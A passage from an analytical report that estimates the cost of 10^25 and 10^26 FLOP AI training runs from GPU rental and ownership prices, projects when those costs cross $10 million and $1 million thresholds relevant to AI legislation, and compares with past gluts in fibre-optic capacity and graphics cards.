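Over the longer period from late 2020 to November 2026, on-demand prices suggest that better chips account for the whole fall in cost. The same run takes seven to eight times fewer GPU-hours on B200s than on A100s. The hourly price nearly doubled, from $4.10 for the A100 to $7.99 for the B200, so the cost of the run fell about fourfold. The A100 price is Amazon's and the B200 price is a median across many cheaper providers, which probably makes the fall look larger than it was.

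Old chips have also become cheaper to rent, but not by enough to make them good value for training. At median on-demand prices in November 2026, a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about $109 million on V100s, $53 million on A100s, $32 million on H100s and $29 million on B200s. A B200 does about 2.25 times the work of an H100 and rents for just over twice as much, so switching from H100s to B200s saves less than 10%.

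### Why the cost rose in 2026

A 10^25 FLOP run on H100s needed the same number of hours in 2026 as in 2025, so its cost rose only because rents did. In the year to late October, rents rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to Ornn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports these figures as relayed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

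Companies that run finished models drove much of the new demand, and they could afford to pay more. SemiAnalysis argued in the spring that users were getting back five to ten times what they spent on AI tools, so rents could rise a lot before customers cut back. The firm based this partly on its own experience with the tools, which is weak evidence for the wider economy, but rents kept rising.

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, gave a similar explanation in November. IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* reports that she said the price of AI output had fallen nearly 60% since May and that this had increased usage and demand for computing. She also said some customers were renewing multi-year leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the original rent. Nvidia benefits when investors believe its chips hold their value, but independent price trackers also show rents rising.

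Some of this demand moved to the older H100 because companies could not get enough of Nvidia's Blackwell and newer Rubin chips, according to 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Ornn's H100 price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, which added almost $5 million to the cost of a 10^25 run. *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, which added another $5 million.

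B200 rents rose less on longer contracts. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, citing Silicon Data, reports that between May and November rents rose 28% on the spot market, 22% on 12-month contracts and 14% on 24-month contracts.

### Could anyone have trained for $8 million in March 2026?

The lowest figure in the year-by-year table is $8.3 million, for a 10^25 run on B200s in early March 2026. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, reports that Ornn's spot index for the B200 was then $2.31 an hour, and the run would have taken 3.6 million GPU-hours. To finish in 90 days, a developer would have needed about 1,650 B200s at that price for the whole period.

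The low price did not last long. According to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian summary of Ornn's data, B200 rental prices had fallen about 23% below their January level, which implies a January price of roughly $3. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026) gives $4.08 for 13 April, and the index reached $4.95 later that month. If the price rose steadily to $4.95 over the first 45 days of a run and then stayed there, a developer paying the spot price throughout would have spent about $15 million.

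Chips were also very hard to find in March. SemiAnalysis reported that it was becoming impossible to rent B200s for any length of time, and that some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers. Its own staff struggled to find 64 chips of the H100 generation, and the run uses about 26 times as many chips (1,650 B200s). A developer who ordered new Blackwell capacity that month would have waited until June or July. By August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), Silicon Data's B200 price was $5.50 to $5.80 an hour, so the run would cost $20 million to $21 million.

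A price index can be low while chips are unavailable if it reflects a few small deals. Tunguz mentions start-ups reselling excess capacity at a discount, and one such sale could lower a spot price even if it didn't include enough chips for a large run. Other measures were higher. The run would cost $13 million at SemiAnalysis' April composite price of $3.68, and nearly $18 million at Silicon Data's January price of just under $5.

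Software could also have erased the saving. When Upstage first moved from H200s to B200s, its training speed rose only 25%. With a gain that small over the H100 generation, the run would take 6.5 million B200-hours and cost $15 million, even at $2.31 an hour.

So a new customer very likely could not have trained a 10^25 FLOP model for $8 million in March 2026. A company that already held a long lease might have come close, since Microsoft's five-year contract with IREN works out at roughly $2.30 per GB300-hour. But Microsoft could have used those hours for something more profitable.

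### Utilisation, precision and cluster size

Plausible changes in training efficiency can affect the cost of a run more than a year of price changes does. The table below starts from the November 2026 median price for a reserved H100, $3.26 an hour, and varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP in BF16 at 35% utilisation | 8.1 million | $26 million |
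| 54% utilisation, as in Nvidia's benchmark | 5.2 million | $17 million |
| 21% utilisation, as in Apertus with overheads | 13.1 million | $43 million |
| FP8, 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as BF16 | 5.1–6.2 million | $17–20 million |
| 10^26 FLOP, ten times the hours | 81 million | $260 million |
| 10^26 FLOP, with 10 to 15% more hours for failures | 89–93 million | $290–300 million |

The estimated cost of Llama 3.1 405B depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. Patel and Nishball calculate that pre-training cost $29.1 million, using benchmark speeds and an owner's cost of $1.42 per H100-hour. At the same hourly cost, the 30.84 million H100-hours that Meta disclosed come to $44 million.

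For a renter in late 2026, the lowest cost estimate comes from efficient 8-bit training on the newest chips. Nvidia's GB300 benchmark implies that a 10^25 FLOP run would take 2.0 million GPU-hours. If reserved B300s at $5.02 an hour could match that speed, the run would cost about $10 million. The chips would have to sustain benchmark speed for the whole run, without failures, and the reservation could last no longer than the run.

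According to Musk, rents were rising for clusters of more than about 5,000 chips. Only the 10^26 run needs a cluster that large, so cluster size matters more for its cost. Suppose rents for small clusters fell 10%, like the November contract rents that Trading Center reports, while rents for large connected clusters rose 10%. A 10^26 run would then cost about 12 times as much as a 10^25 run, or 13 to 14 times as much with the extra hours for failures.

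Sen reported that SpaceX asked roughly $5 per GPU-hour for about 50,000 H200s, the only public asking price for a cluster large enough for a 10^26 FLOP run. The cluster could complete the run in about 68 days for $405 million. The hourly price is 8% above Sarı's on-demand median of $4.61 for the H200 but well below Ornn's transaction price, so it's unclear whether SpaceX was charging a premium for the cluster's size or offering a discount.

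Most clusters of that size are not for rent by the month. SemiAnalysis says that large AI companies dominate the market for contracts of four to five years, which typically cover 24,000 GB300s or more. At $3.20 per chip per hour, the average rate on Nscale's long contracts, a 10^26 run would use about $115 million of computing. But renting 24,000 chips for five years at that rate would commit the developer to $3.4 billion.

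### Lawmakers' $100 million

When California's legislature was debating SB 1047 in the second quarter of 2024, a 10^26 run would have cost about $190 million on one-year H100 contracts and $316 million on demand. The bill's $100 million threshold was well below both prices, while the figure of "hundreds of millions of dollars" in the later analysis of SB 53 was about right. In October 2025, when contract prices were lowest, the run would still have cost $138 million.

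The main exception is the B200 in March 2026, when a 10^26 run would have cost $83 million at the Ornn index price of $2.31 an hour. If the original RAISE Act had been in force and regulators had accepted the index as the average cloud price, the act would not have covered the model. By November, the same run cost $290 million on B200s at the median on-demand price.

For a hyperscaler that owns its chips, $100 million is now closer to the upper end of the range. At SemiAnalysis' July 2026 costs, a 10^26 run comes to $95 million on H100s and $62 million on B200s. The European Commission's figure of "tens of millions of Euros" for a 10^25 run rests on data from 2023. It still matches what most renters would pay in late 2026, because the rise in rents has undone much of the earlier fall.

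## When each run falls under $10 million and $1 million if hardware trends hold

Suppose the cost of a training run falls as fast as the price per unit of AI chips' computing speed has since 2023. A 10^25 FLOP run that cost a renter $25 million in November 2026 would then drop below $10 million in early 2029 and below $1 million at the end of 2034. A 10^26 FLOP run that cost $250 million would drop below $10 million at the end of 2034 and below $1 million in 2040. These dates assume that rents follow hardware prices, but in 2026 they did not.

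### How fast price-performance has grown

In 2022, Epoch AI fitted a trend to the price-performance (computing speed per dollar of purchase price) of 470 GPU models that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew 33% a year. For the 26 models that researchers had used for machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years, or grew 40% a year. Epoch AI trusted the slower figure more, because the faster one might only reflect AI developers starting to buy better GPUs.

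Epoch AI's 2026 study covers 24 AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025. For each quarter, Epoch divided the combined speed of all the chips sold by the total spent on them. This ratio grew 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went on H100s, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips, which made up 79% of spending by the end of 2025. The 49% rate therefore averages a period of slow growth and a jump from a single change of chip generation, which is a weak basis for a forecast that runs to 2034.

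The two studies measured speed differently. The older one used 32-bit arithmetic, which developers now seldom use for most of a training run. The newer one multiplied a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the bits gets the same score. The GB300 scores unusually well because its 4-bit speed is more than double its 8-bit speed. Refitting the trend with the GB300's 8-bit speed lowers the growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year. According to Epoch AI's 2022 review, a 2019 analysis by Bergal also got different results for different number formats, with doubling times of 4.4 years in 32-bit arithmetic, 3.0 years in 16-bit, and 1.8 years for a 16-bit operation that combines a multiplication and an addition.

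The two studies also weighted chips differently. The 2022 study counted every GPU model equally, regardless of sales, and based its trend on release dates. The 2026 study weighted chips by spending, so a new chip raises the average only once buyers receive it in quantity. For prices, Epoch AI merged two existing databases in the first study, while in the second it estimated what customers paid from reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of orders.

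Inflation makes less difference. The rate is 49% in constant dollars and 45% in nominal dollars. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) presents a similar series in constant dollars, but it uses 32-bit precision and counts only the GPU's purchase price. None of these series includes electricity or buildings.

Measured training speeds support a growth rate close to the 2026 estimate. In NVIDIA's benchmark entries, the GB300 trained Llama 3.1 405B more than four times as fast as the H100 generation. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) puts the total cost of owning a GB300 about 70% above that of an H100, so the GB300 provides roughly 2.4 times as much training per dollar. Sales of the two chips began a little over two years apart, which means training per dollar grew about 45% a year. Part of the gain came from better software and from 4-bit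 training.

### The projection

If price-performance grows at a constant rate and the cost of a run falls in proportion, the time until the run reaches a target cost is:

years = ln(present cost ÷ target cost) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth)

A 10^25 run that costs $25 million, near the middle of the range of November 2026 prices, would reach $10 million after ln(25 ÷ 10) ÷ ln(1.49) = 0.92 ÷ 0.40 = 2.3 years, where ln is the natural logarithm. It would reach $1 million after 8.1 years. Because these targets are in nominal dollars, 45% is strictly a better rate to use than 49%, and it gives 2.5 and 8.7 years.

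A 10^26 run costs ten times as much as a 10^25 run. Its cost would fall below the $100 million threshold in the early California and New York bills after 2.3 years. It would reach $10 million after 8.1 years, the same time a 10^25 run would take to reach $1 million, and would itself reach $1 million after 13.8 years.

The table below uses the 2022 study's 33% as the slow trend, the 2026 study's 49% as the middle trend, and the top of the 2026 study's interval, 66%, as the fast trend. The starting prices are the lowest contract rental prices of 2025 and the on-demand H100 rental prices of November 2026.

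| Starting cost of a 10^25 run | Yearly growth | 10^25 under $10 million | 10^25 under $1 million, or 10^26 under $10 million | 10^26 under $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $14 million, October 2025 | 33% | 1.2 years (late 2026) | 9.4 years (2035) | 17.5 years (2043) |
| | 49% | 0.8 years (August 2026) | 6.6 years (2032) | 12.4 years (2038) |
| | 66% | 0.7 years (June 2026) | 5.2 years (2031) | 9.8 years (2035) |
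| $25 million, November 2026 | 33% | 3.3 years (2030) | 11.4 years (2038) | 19.6 years (2046) |
| | 49% | 2.3 years (2029) | 8.1 years (2034) | 13.8 years (2040) |
| | 66% | 1.8 years (2028) | 6.4 years (2033) | 10.9 years (2037) |
| $32 million, November 2026 | 33% | 4.1 years (2031) | 12.3 years (2039) | 20.5 years (2047) |
| | 49% | 2.9 years (2029) | 8.7 years (2035) | 14.5 years (2041) |
| | 66% | 2.3 years (2029) | 6.8 years (2033) | 11.4 years (2038) |

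The choice of hardware trend matters more for distant cost thresholds than for near ones. For a 10^25 FLOP run starting at $25 million, it shifts the date the cost falls under $10 million by a year and a half, and the date it falls under $1 million by five years.

The projection applies better to companies that own their chips than to those that rent them, because the studies measured purchase prices. If performance per dollar improves 49% a year, a hyperscaler that could complete a 10^25 run on B200s for $6.2 million in July 2026 could do it for less than $1 million in early 2031. Its cost for a 10^26 run would fall below $10 million at the same time.

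Published forecasts cover price-performance rather than the cost of a run of fixed size. The best known is in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. By Epoch AI's reading, Cotra assumed that price-performance would double every 2.5 years around 2025, almost exactly the rate the 2022 study later found in historical data.

### Rents have not followed the trend

At on-demand rental prices, a 10^25 FLOP run cost $110 million on A100s in late 2020. If compute per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, the rate Cotra used, the same run would cost $29 million in October 2025 and $21 million in November 2026. The actual cost was $21 million on H100s in 2025 and $29 million on B200s in 2026. So the forecast was about $8 million too high in 2025 and too low by about the same amount in 2026, although the prices come from different sets of providers.

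The faster 2026 estimate was less accurate over the short period available. It implied that the on-demand cost would fall from $21 million in October 2025 to $15 million in August 2026, but in August the run cost $27 million on H100s and $22 million on B200s. Over the whole six years, the amount of on-demand computing a dollar could rent grew about 25% a year. At that rate, the cost of the $25 million run would fall to $10 million at the start of 2031 and $1 million in 2041.

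A steady fall in rents depends on chips losing value as better ones appear. According to an Andreessen Horowitz analysis that Asianet Newsable reported in October 2026, rents for every GPU the firm tracked were 9% to 143% above what straight-line depreciation over six years would imply. *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다"…네비우스, AI 투자 거품론 반박* quotes a stronger claim from Chase Lochmiller, chief executive of the data-centre company Crusoe. He said that A100s cost more to rent than in 2020 or 2021, and H100s more than in 2023. His H100 claim fits one-year contract prices from 2023, but his A100 claim does not fit list prices, since Amazon charged about $4.10 an hour in late 2020 and the median in November 2026 was about $1.90. He may have meant his own company's contracts.

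The gap is likely to last, partly because new chips improve faster at running models than at training them. Nishball and colleagues found that a well-tuned GB300 system generated about 17 times as many tokens per chip as an H100 system in 8-bit arithmetic, and 32 times as many when the GB300 used 4-bit. The training gain was only a little over fourfold. Companies that serve models to customers can therefore pay much more for a new chip than its training speed would justify, and a developer renting it for training has to match that price.

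Sellers expect the shortage to continue. Marc Boroditsky, chief revenue officer of Nebius, reportedly expects the data centres opening in 2027 to sell all their computing capacity, and thinks 2028 could be similar. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and he was speaking in October, before November's price cuts.

### Vera Rubin

Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs in each rack. The neocloud CoreWeave had it running by early October 2026, with the software company Cognition as its first customer, according to the Russian report *Покупать физический сервер необязательно* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* puts the platform's revenue at nearly $20 billion for the quarter to 25 October, its first quarter of production shipments. 박 (2026) reports in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that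 by the start of December Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks, or 72,000 GPUs, a month.

The supply of Nvidia racks should grow a good deal in 2027. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Wanted 30,000 Nvidia Racks but May Get 20,000* cites a GF Securities analyst's estimate of 96,000 racks for the year. Nvidia has not confirmed the estimate or published a price for the racks.

How much cheaper Rubin makes training depends on the number format and on whether one uses the chip price or the rack price. The table compares Rubin's peak speeds in NVIDIA's current specifications with those of the GB300. It uses chip prices of $42,000 for a GB300 and $55,000 for a Rubin GPU, and rack prices of about $4 million for the GB300 and $7.8 million for Rubin. Both Rubin prices and the GB300 rack price are from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*, which draws on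 Morgan Stanley estimates.

| Format | GB300, trillion FLOP/s | Rubin, trillion FLOP/s | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar of chip price | Gain per dollar of rack price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2,500 | 4,000 | 1.6 times | 1.2 times | 0.8 times |
| FP8 | 5,000 | 17,500 | 3.5 times | 2.7 times | 1.8 times |
| FP4 | 15,000 | 35,000 | 2.3 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |

Rubin offers 1.8 times the GB300's price-performance by the method of Epoch AI's 2026 study, which uses only the chip's price and its performance in its best number format. The GB300 had been on sale for a little over a year, so this would keep the trend above 49% a year. But training also requires the rack, and at rack prices, a developer who trains in BF16 gets less performance per dollar from Rubin than from the GB300.

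The rack prices are the least reliable numbers in this comparison. A source told Tom's Hardware that GB300 racks cost $6 million to $6.5 million and that sellers were quoting $5 million to $7 million for Vera Rubin, which would mean hardly any increase (*Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*). Some of those quotes came without a proper warranty. Nishball and colleagues, whose figures fall between the two accounts, estimate the capital cost per watt at $37.40 for the GB300 and $38.10 for Vera Rubin, while the chip's power rises from 1,400 to 2,300 watts. If the rest of the system's power rises in proportion, each GPU costs its owner about two-thirds more.

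### A 10^25 run on Rubin

No public benchmark shows how fast Rubin trains a large model. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists training results from June 2026, but Vera Rubin appears only in the inference tests. Nvidia projects that Rubin could train a 10-trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 100 trillion tokens in one month with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200. In reinforcement learning, CoreWeave's Rubin system processed 3.8 times as much per GPU as a GB200. This is evidence of a large gain, but pre-training may gain less because reinforcement learning includes a lot of text generation, at which Rubin is especially good.

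The one public rental price for Vera Rubin comes from the cloud provider Civo, which advertises early access from $11 an hour, by reservation only (Civo's *Be first to deploy NVIDIA Vera Rubin*). That is 16% more than the $9.50 Nebius charged for an on-demand B300 from October. At Civo's price, the cost of a 10^25 run depends almost entirely on whether Nvidia's projection is right.

| Assumption | GPU-hours for 10^25 FLOP | Cost at $11 an hour | Break-even rent for $10 million |
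|---|---|---|---|
| 35% of BF16 peak | 2.0 million | $22 million | $5 |
| A quarter of the B200's 3.6 million hours | 0.9 million | $10 million | $11 |
| A quarter of the GB300's 2.0 million hours | 0.5 million | $5.5 million | $20 |

The last row is very optimistic because it applies a projected gain over the GB200 to a benchmark of the faster GB300, and that benchmark did not include time lost to crashes. The middle row is plausible for a skilled team training in 8 bits. If such a team could rent about 420 Rubin GPUs for 90 days at $11 per GPU-hour, it could already complete a 10^25 run for about $10 million, more than two years before the middle trend's date. But Civo's reservation terms may not allow such a short rental, and its listed price is "from $11," so some customers probably pay more.

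An owner would pay less than a renter. At $7.8 million a rack, each GPU costs $108,000, and a 100-megawatt site holds 40,000 GPUs according to Nvidia's specifications. With a six-year life and the same cost of capital and running costs as for the GB300, each GPU costs about $3.80 per hour of use. A 10^25 FLOP run then costs $3.5 million to $8 million, not counting the network between racks.

### Dearer memory and higher prices

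Hardware prices may stop following the old trend. Nishball and colleagues reported in May 2026 that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year. Morgan Stanley estimates that the memory in a Vera Rubin rack costs about $2 million, which is a quarter of the rack's total cost and more than five times the cost of the memory in a GB300 rack. Part of the increase comes from extra capacity, since the Vera Rubin rack has three times as much main memory as a GB200 rack and includes about $1 million of storage.

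Buyers have not yet paid the full increase. Nvidia has been absorbing higher costs to honour existing orders, and expects this to cut its gross margin from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%. It plans new prices for its 2028 fiscal year, which begins in early 2027, but has not said how large the increases will be. The company has also committed to $390 billion of future supply, up from $279 billion three months earlier, mostly because of new multi-year memory contracts. Those contracts should secure more chips for 2027 and 2028, but they could also keep Nvidia's costs high if memory prices fall.

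Nishball and colleagues think Nvidia has room to charge more because Vera Rubin is worth so much to companies that run models. In this generation the main memory comes in removable modules, which Nvidia can price separately. They suggest that Nvidia could pay about $10 per gigabyte for the memory and sell it at a 60% margin. The 54 terabytes in a rack would then sell for $1.35 million, or almost $19,000 per GPU. The $7.8 million estimate may already include some of this.

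### The chips after Rubin

Under the middle trend, the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run on rented chips falls below $10 million in early 2029, when the newest chips should be Nvidia's Rubin Ultra and Feynman. As of March 2026, Nvidia planned to release Rubin Ultra in 2027, with four computing dies and a terabyte of memory per package, and Feynman, which has stacked dies, in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026).

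The schedule has probably slipped since. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) relays a SemiAnalysis report that problems with a circuit board had delayed Rubin Ultra's new rack, and that Nvidia had dropped a stopgap design after customers objected. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact, but *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) notes that the company did not address the rack's delay.

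Early reported prices for Rubin Ultra are hard to believe. At $7 million to $8.8 million for a rack of 144 packages, each package would cost $49,000 to $61,000. That is about half of what Morgan Stanley's estimate implies for a Rubin GPU, which has less silicon and memory. The reports circulated before Nvidia had finished designing the chip. If a generation that doubles price-performance arrived a year late, buyers would stay on older hardware and the projected date would slip by up to a year.

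### Running out of bits

Much of the recent gain in speed per dollar came from using fewer bits per number. Between the H100's arrival in March 2023 and Rubin's in October 2026, the chip price rose from $30,000 to $55,000, while speed per dollar grew about 25% a year in BF16 and about 55% a year in FP8. The middle trend of 49% is therefore realistic only for developers who train in 8 bits or fewer and get most of the advertised speed.

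Chip design has kept improving despite the 16-bit figure. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that the 16-bit speed of AI chips had grown 36% a year, and that lower-precision formats added further gains. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed grew slightly faster than that. Chip prices also rose, which offset part of the gain.

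Moving to 8 bits cuts a developer's costs only once. The next step is 4-bit training, which is still unproven for a whole run of 10^25 FLOP. Precision can't go much lower than 4 bits, because a 2-bit number can take only four values.

If hardware then improved only at the 16-bit rate of 25% a year, the cost of a $25 million run would take 14 years to fall to $1 million. Even if 4-bit training brought one further gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times, as the move from BF16 to FP8 did on the H100, the fall would take 12 to 13 years. The cost would reach $1 million in 2039 or 2040, about five years later than under the middle trend.

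## What a collapse in rents could do: past gluts and running costs

If costs follow the hardware trend, a 10^25 FLOP run that cost $25 million in November 2026 will fall below $10 million in early 2029. A glut of chips could cause the same fall within about a year, because rents depend on supply and demand as well as hardware prices. The break-even rent for each target cost is that cost divided by the GPU-hours the run needs.

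| Run and target cost | H100 | B200 | GB300 at Nvidia's benchmark speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 for $10 million, or 10^26 for $100 million | $1.23 | $2.78 | $5.00 |
| 10^25 for $1 million, or 10^26 for $10 million | $0.12 | $0.28 | $0.50 |
| 10^26 for $1 million | $0.012 | $0.028 | $0.05 |

In late November 2026, according to the newsletter writer Waters (2026), Ornn's transaction price for the H100 was $3.19 an hour and the median market price for the B200 was $8.19. Rents would have to fall 61% on H100s or 66% on B200s for a 10^25 FLOP run to cost $10 million, and 96% or 97% for it to cost $1 million.

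### Why rents have a floor

Once a company has bought a chip, it can't get the money back by leaving the chip idle. If an H100 costs 16 cents an hour to run, an owner who rents it out for 50 cents may never recover the purchase price but is still 34 cents an hour better off than with the chip switched off. At a rent of 10 cents, the owner loses 6 cents an hour and does better to switch it off. As owners switch off their chips, supply shrinks until rents rise back to roughly the running cost.

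Electricity is the easiest part of the running cost to measure. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), Latif, Newkirk and colleagues metered a server with eight H100s while it trained a 13-billion-parameter language model for eight hours. The median draw was 7.92 kilowatts, or 0.99 kilowatts per chip. A stress test that loaded every processor in the server reached only 8.48 kilowatts, so a heavier training job would not use much more. The manufacturer's rated maximum is 10.2 kilowatts. According to *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025), many estimates of training energy multiply the rated maximum by the training time, which would overstate this server's use by 29%.

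At 0.99 kilowatts per chip, the 8.1 million H100-hours of a 10^25 run use 8.0 gigawatt-hours. Assuming that cooling, power losses and the network between servers add 20%, and that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering an H100 costs just under 10 cents an hour, and the run uses about $770,000 of electricity. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity would cost $480,000, and at 12 cents, $1.15 million.

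Staff, repairs and other operating expenses bring the cost to about 16 cents per H100-hour, based on Epoch AI's figures for a one-gigawatt site. The full running cost of 49 cents estimated earlier also includes the building. An owner who has already paid for the building can ignore its cost when deciding whether to switch a chip off. A tenant usually has to keep paying until the lease ends, so the building hardly affects the decision at first. It matters more over several years, because the owner could fill the space with newer chips or give it up.

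| Cost per hour, and per 10^25 run | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity only | $0.10 ($0.8 million) | $0.17 ($0.6 million) |
| All operating expenses | $0.16 ($1.3 million) | $0.24 ($0.9 million) |
| Operating expenses and building | $0.49 ($4.0 million) | $0.72 ($2.6 million) |

The B200 column uses the GB300's power draw, which is probably slightly too high for a B200. Even with that figure, a 10^25 run on B200s could cost under $1 million if owners charged barely more than their operating costs. An H100 rent low enough to bring the run under $1 million would not cover the H100's operating costs.

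The floor is approximate. Latif and colleagues' server drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle, so an owner who leaves idle servers on already pays for almost a quarter of the electricity a busy server uses and could accept a slightly lower rent. An owner who must pay for a fixed amount of power, used or not, could accept even less. Some single listings are already close to the floor. In September 2026, GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* showed an H100 at 15.8 cents an hour and a V100 at 5.3 cents. Typical H100 rents were about 20 times higher. These were the lowest listings across more than 35 providers, probably for one or a few chips, and nobody could have assembled 3,750 H100s at that price.

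A 10^26 run could not be done for $1 million on any of these chips. Its electricity alone would cost $7.7 million on H100s and about $6 million on B200s. Electricity would have to cost about one cent per kilowatt-hour for the H100 bill to fall below $1 million. Even GB300s running at Nvidia's benchmark speed would use more than $3 million of electricity. On the newer Rubin chips, electricity would cost about $1 million only under the most optimistic speed assumption, which would leave nothing for other running costs.

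### Fibre after 2001

The best-documented glut of computing infrastructure is in long-distance fibre-optic cable. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid cable between cities because they believed internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, when it was doubling about once a year. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* reports that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of installed fibre grew fivefold and the amount of data each strand could carry grew a hundredfold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

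Bandwidth prices fell by around two-thirds a year. *Beyond the Turmoil* (Gerena) cites data from the research firm TeleGeography showing that a high-speed link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002, a fall of 89% in two years. *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002) reports that, in the firm's wider survey, prices between major cities in the United States and Europe dropped about 70% in each of the three years to April 2002, which compounds to a fall of 97%.

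TeleGeography's analysts had trouble telling when bandwidth prices had stopped falling. In April 2001 the firm reported that European prices had levelled off, but a few months later they fell another 60 to 70%. A year after that report, it thought the glut was unlikely to push prices any lower because they were already at or below cost. By August 2002, several carriers had again introduced much more aggressive prices, TeleGeography's research director wrote in the trade press (Beckert (2002), in *Bandwidth price collapse*).

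Bankruptcy allowed companies to keep cutting prices. A company short of cash might sell capacity for less than it had cost to build in order to make its next debt payment. In October 2001, a carrier offered rights to a transpacific link for $1 million to $1.5 million, well below the cable's estimated cost. Beckert also noted that a company emerging from bankruptcy might have acquired its network for a tenth of the cost of building one, so it could undercut any rival still repaying its debts. One chief executive told him that going bankrupt was almost becoming necessary to stay competitive.

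The buyers were mostly organisations that had a use for the capacity and cash to spend. The Indian telecoms company VSNL bought Tyco's global undersea network in 2004 for $130 million, according to Business Standard. An analyst quoted by Light Reading estimated that Tyco had spent about $3 billion building it, but warned that undersea cables are expensive to maintain. American universities and research institutes acquired unused fibre for their own networks (Corbato and Cotter, 2005). Cogent Communications also bought unused fibre and sold capacity to YouTube and eBay, often at a quarter of its competitors' prices (Techdirt's *At Least One Broadband Provider Is Happy To Be A Dumb Pipe*). By September 2005 Google was putting together its own worldwide network, according to Light Reading's *Google's Own Private Internet* (2005).

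AI chips differ from fibre in ways that make an equally deep fall less likely. Most of the fibre had never carried traffic. Deseret News reported in June 2001 that about 95% of it was idle, and Beckert later told Wired that only about 11% of the fibre between major cities was in use. AI chips were almost impossible to rent in March 2026. New equipment at the ends of a cable could also multiply the traffic an existing strand carried, whereas a chip's peak speed is fixed at the factory. Chips also go out of date within several years, while fibre lasts for decades, so retirements would shrink a chip glut sooner.

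Some customers gained nothing from the fibre glut. Companies had overbuilt the routes between big cities, but there was much less spare capacity within those cities, and a fast connection in a rural area could cost 10 to 20 times as much as in a city. A glut of AI chips could also consist mostly of small groups of servers in scattered buildings. Developers who needed tens of thousands of connected chips for a 10^26 run might then benefit little from the fall in prices.

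### Graphics cards after 2018 and 2022

Another precedent involves Nvidia's own products. People could use graphics cards made for video games to "mine" cryptocurrencies such as Ethereum, which means doing calculations in exchange for newly issued coins. When coin prices rose, miners bought so many cards that shortages drove card prices far above the makers' list prices. The miners stopped buying and sold their cards when coin prices fell.

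In 2018, Nvidia's GTX 1080 fell from $1,399 to $500 and the cheaper GTX 1060 from $430 to $280, according to HotHardware's *Bitcoin Crash Brings GPU Price Cuts For Gamers*. AMD's Radeon RX Vega 64 sold for over $1,500 in January and for $399 new by the end of the year, a drop of 73% (TechPowerUp). TechSpot's *Nvidia's share price plummets in wake of cryptocurrency crash* reports that Nvidia was left with "excess channel inventory", its term for unsold cards at distributors and shops. In March 2019, card makers were still cutting prices to clear their warehouses (PC Perspective, 2019).

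The 2022 fall was about as fast. Average graphics card prices on eBay dropped 57% between 1 January and 1 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Graphics Card Prices Slid Another 14% in June, Down 57% Since January* (2022). The RTX 3090 went from $2,918 to $1,043. Most of the fall came before Ethereum stopped using mining on 14 September, because mining had already become less profitable. Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022) estimates that roughly 20 million graphics cards were still mining at the time of the switch.

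The 57% fall in 2022 mostly removed the premium that buyers had paid during the shortage. In July of that year a used RTX 3080 cost $707, against a list price of $700, and some of the most expensive cards sold for 20 to 30% below list. H100 and B200 rents in late 2026 also include a large shortage premium, so they could fall by more than half without dropping far below the cost of owning a new chip. The GB300, for instance, costs $2.43 an hour to own over six years, and the $10 million break-even rent for the similar B200 is $2.78.

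Gamers, who numbered in the millions, bought the used cards, usually one at a time. Nvidia could also absorb the loss because miners were a side business. Its cryptocurrency revenue fell to $18 million in one quarter of 2018, while its total revenue grew 40% (GameDaily.biz). AI companies, however, are Nvidia's main customers, and there is no larger group of buyers for used AI servers, which need data-centre power and cooling. In this respect, a bust in AI chips could be worse than either graphics-card bust.

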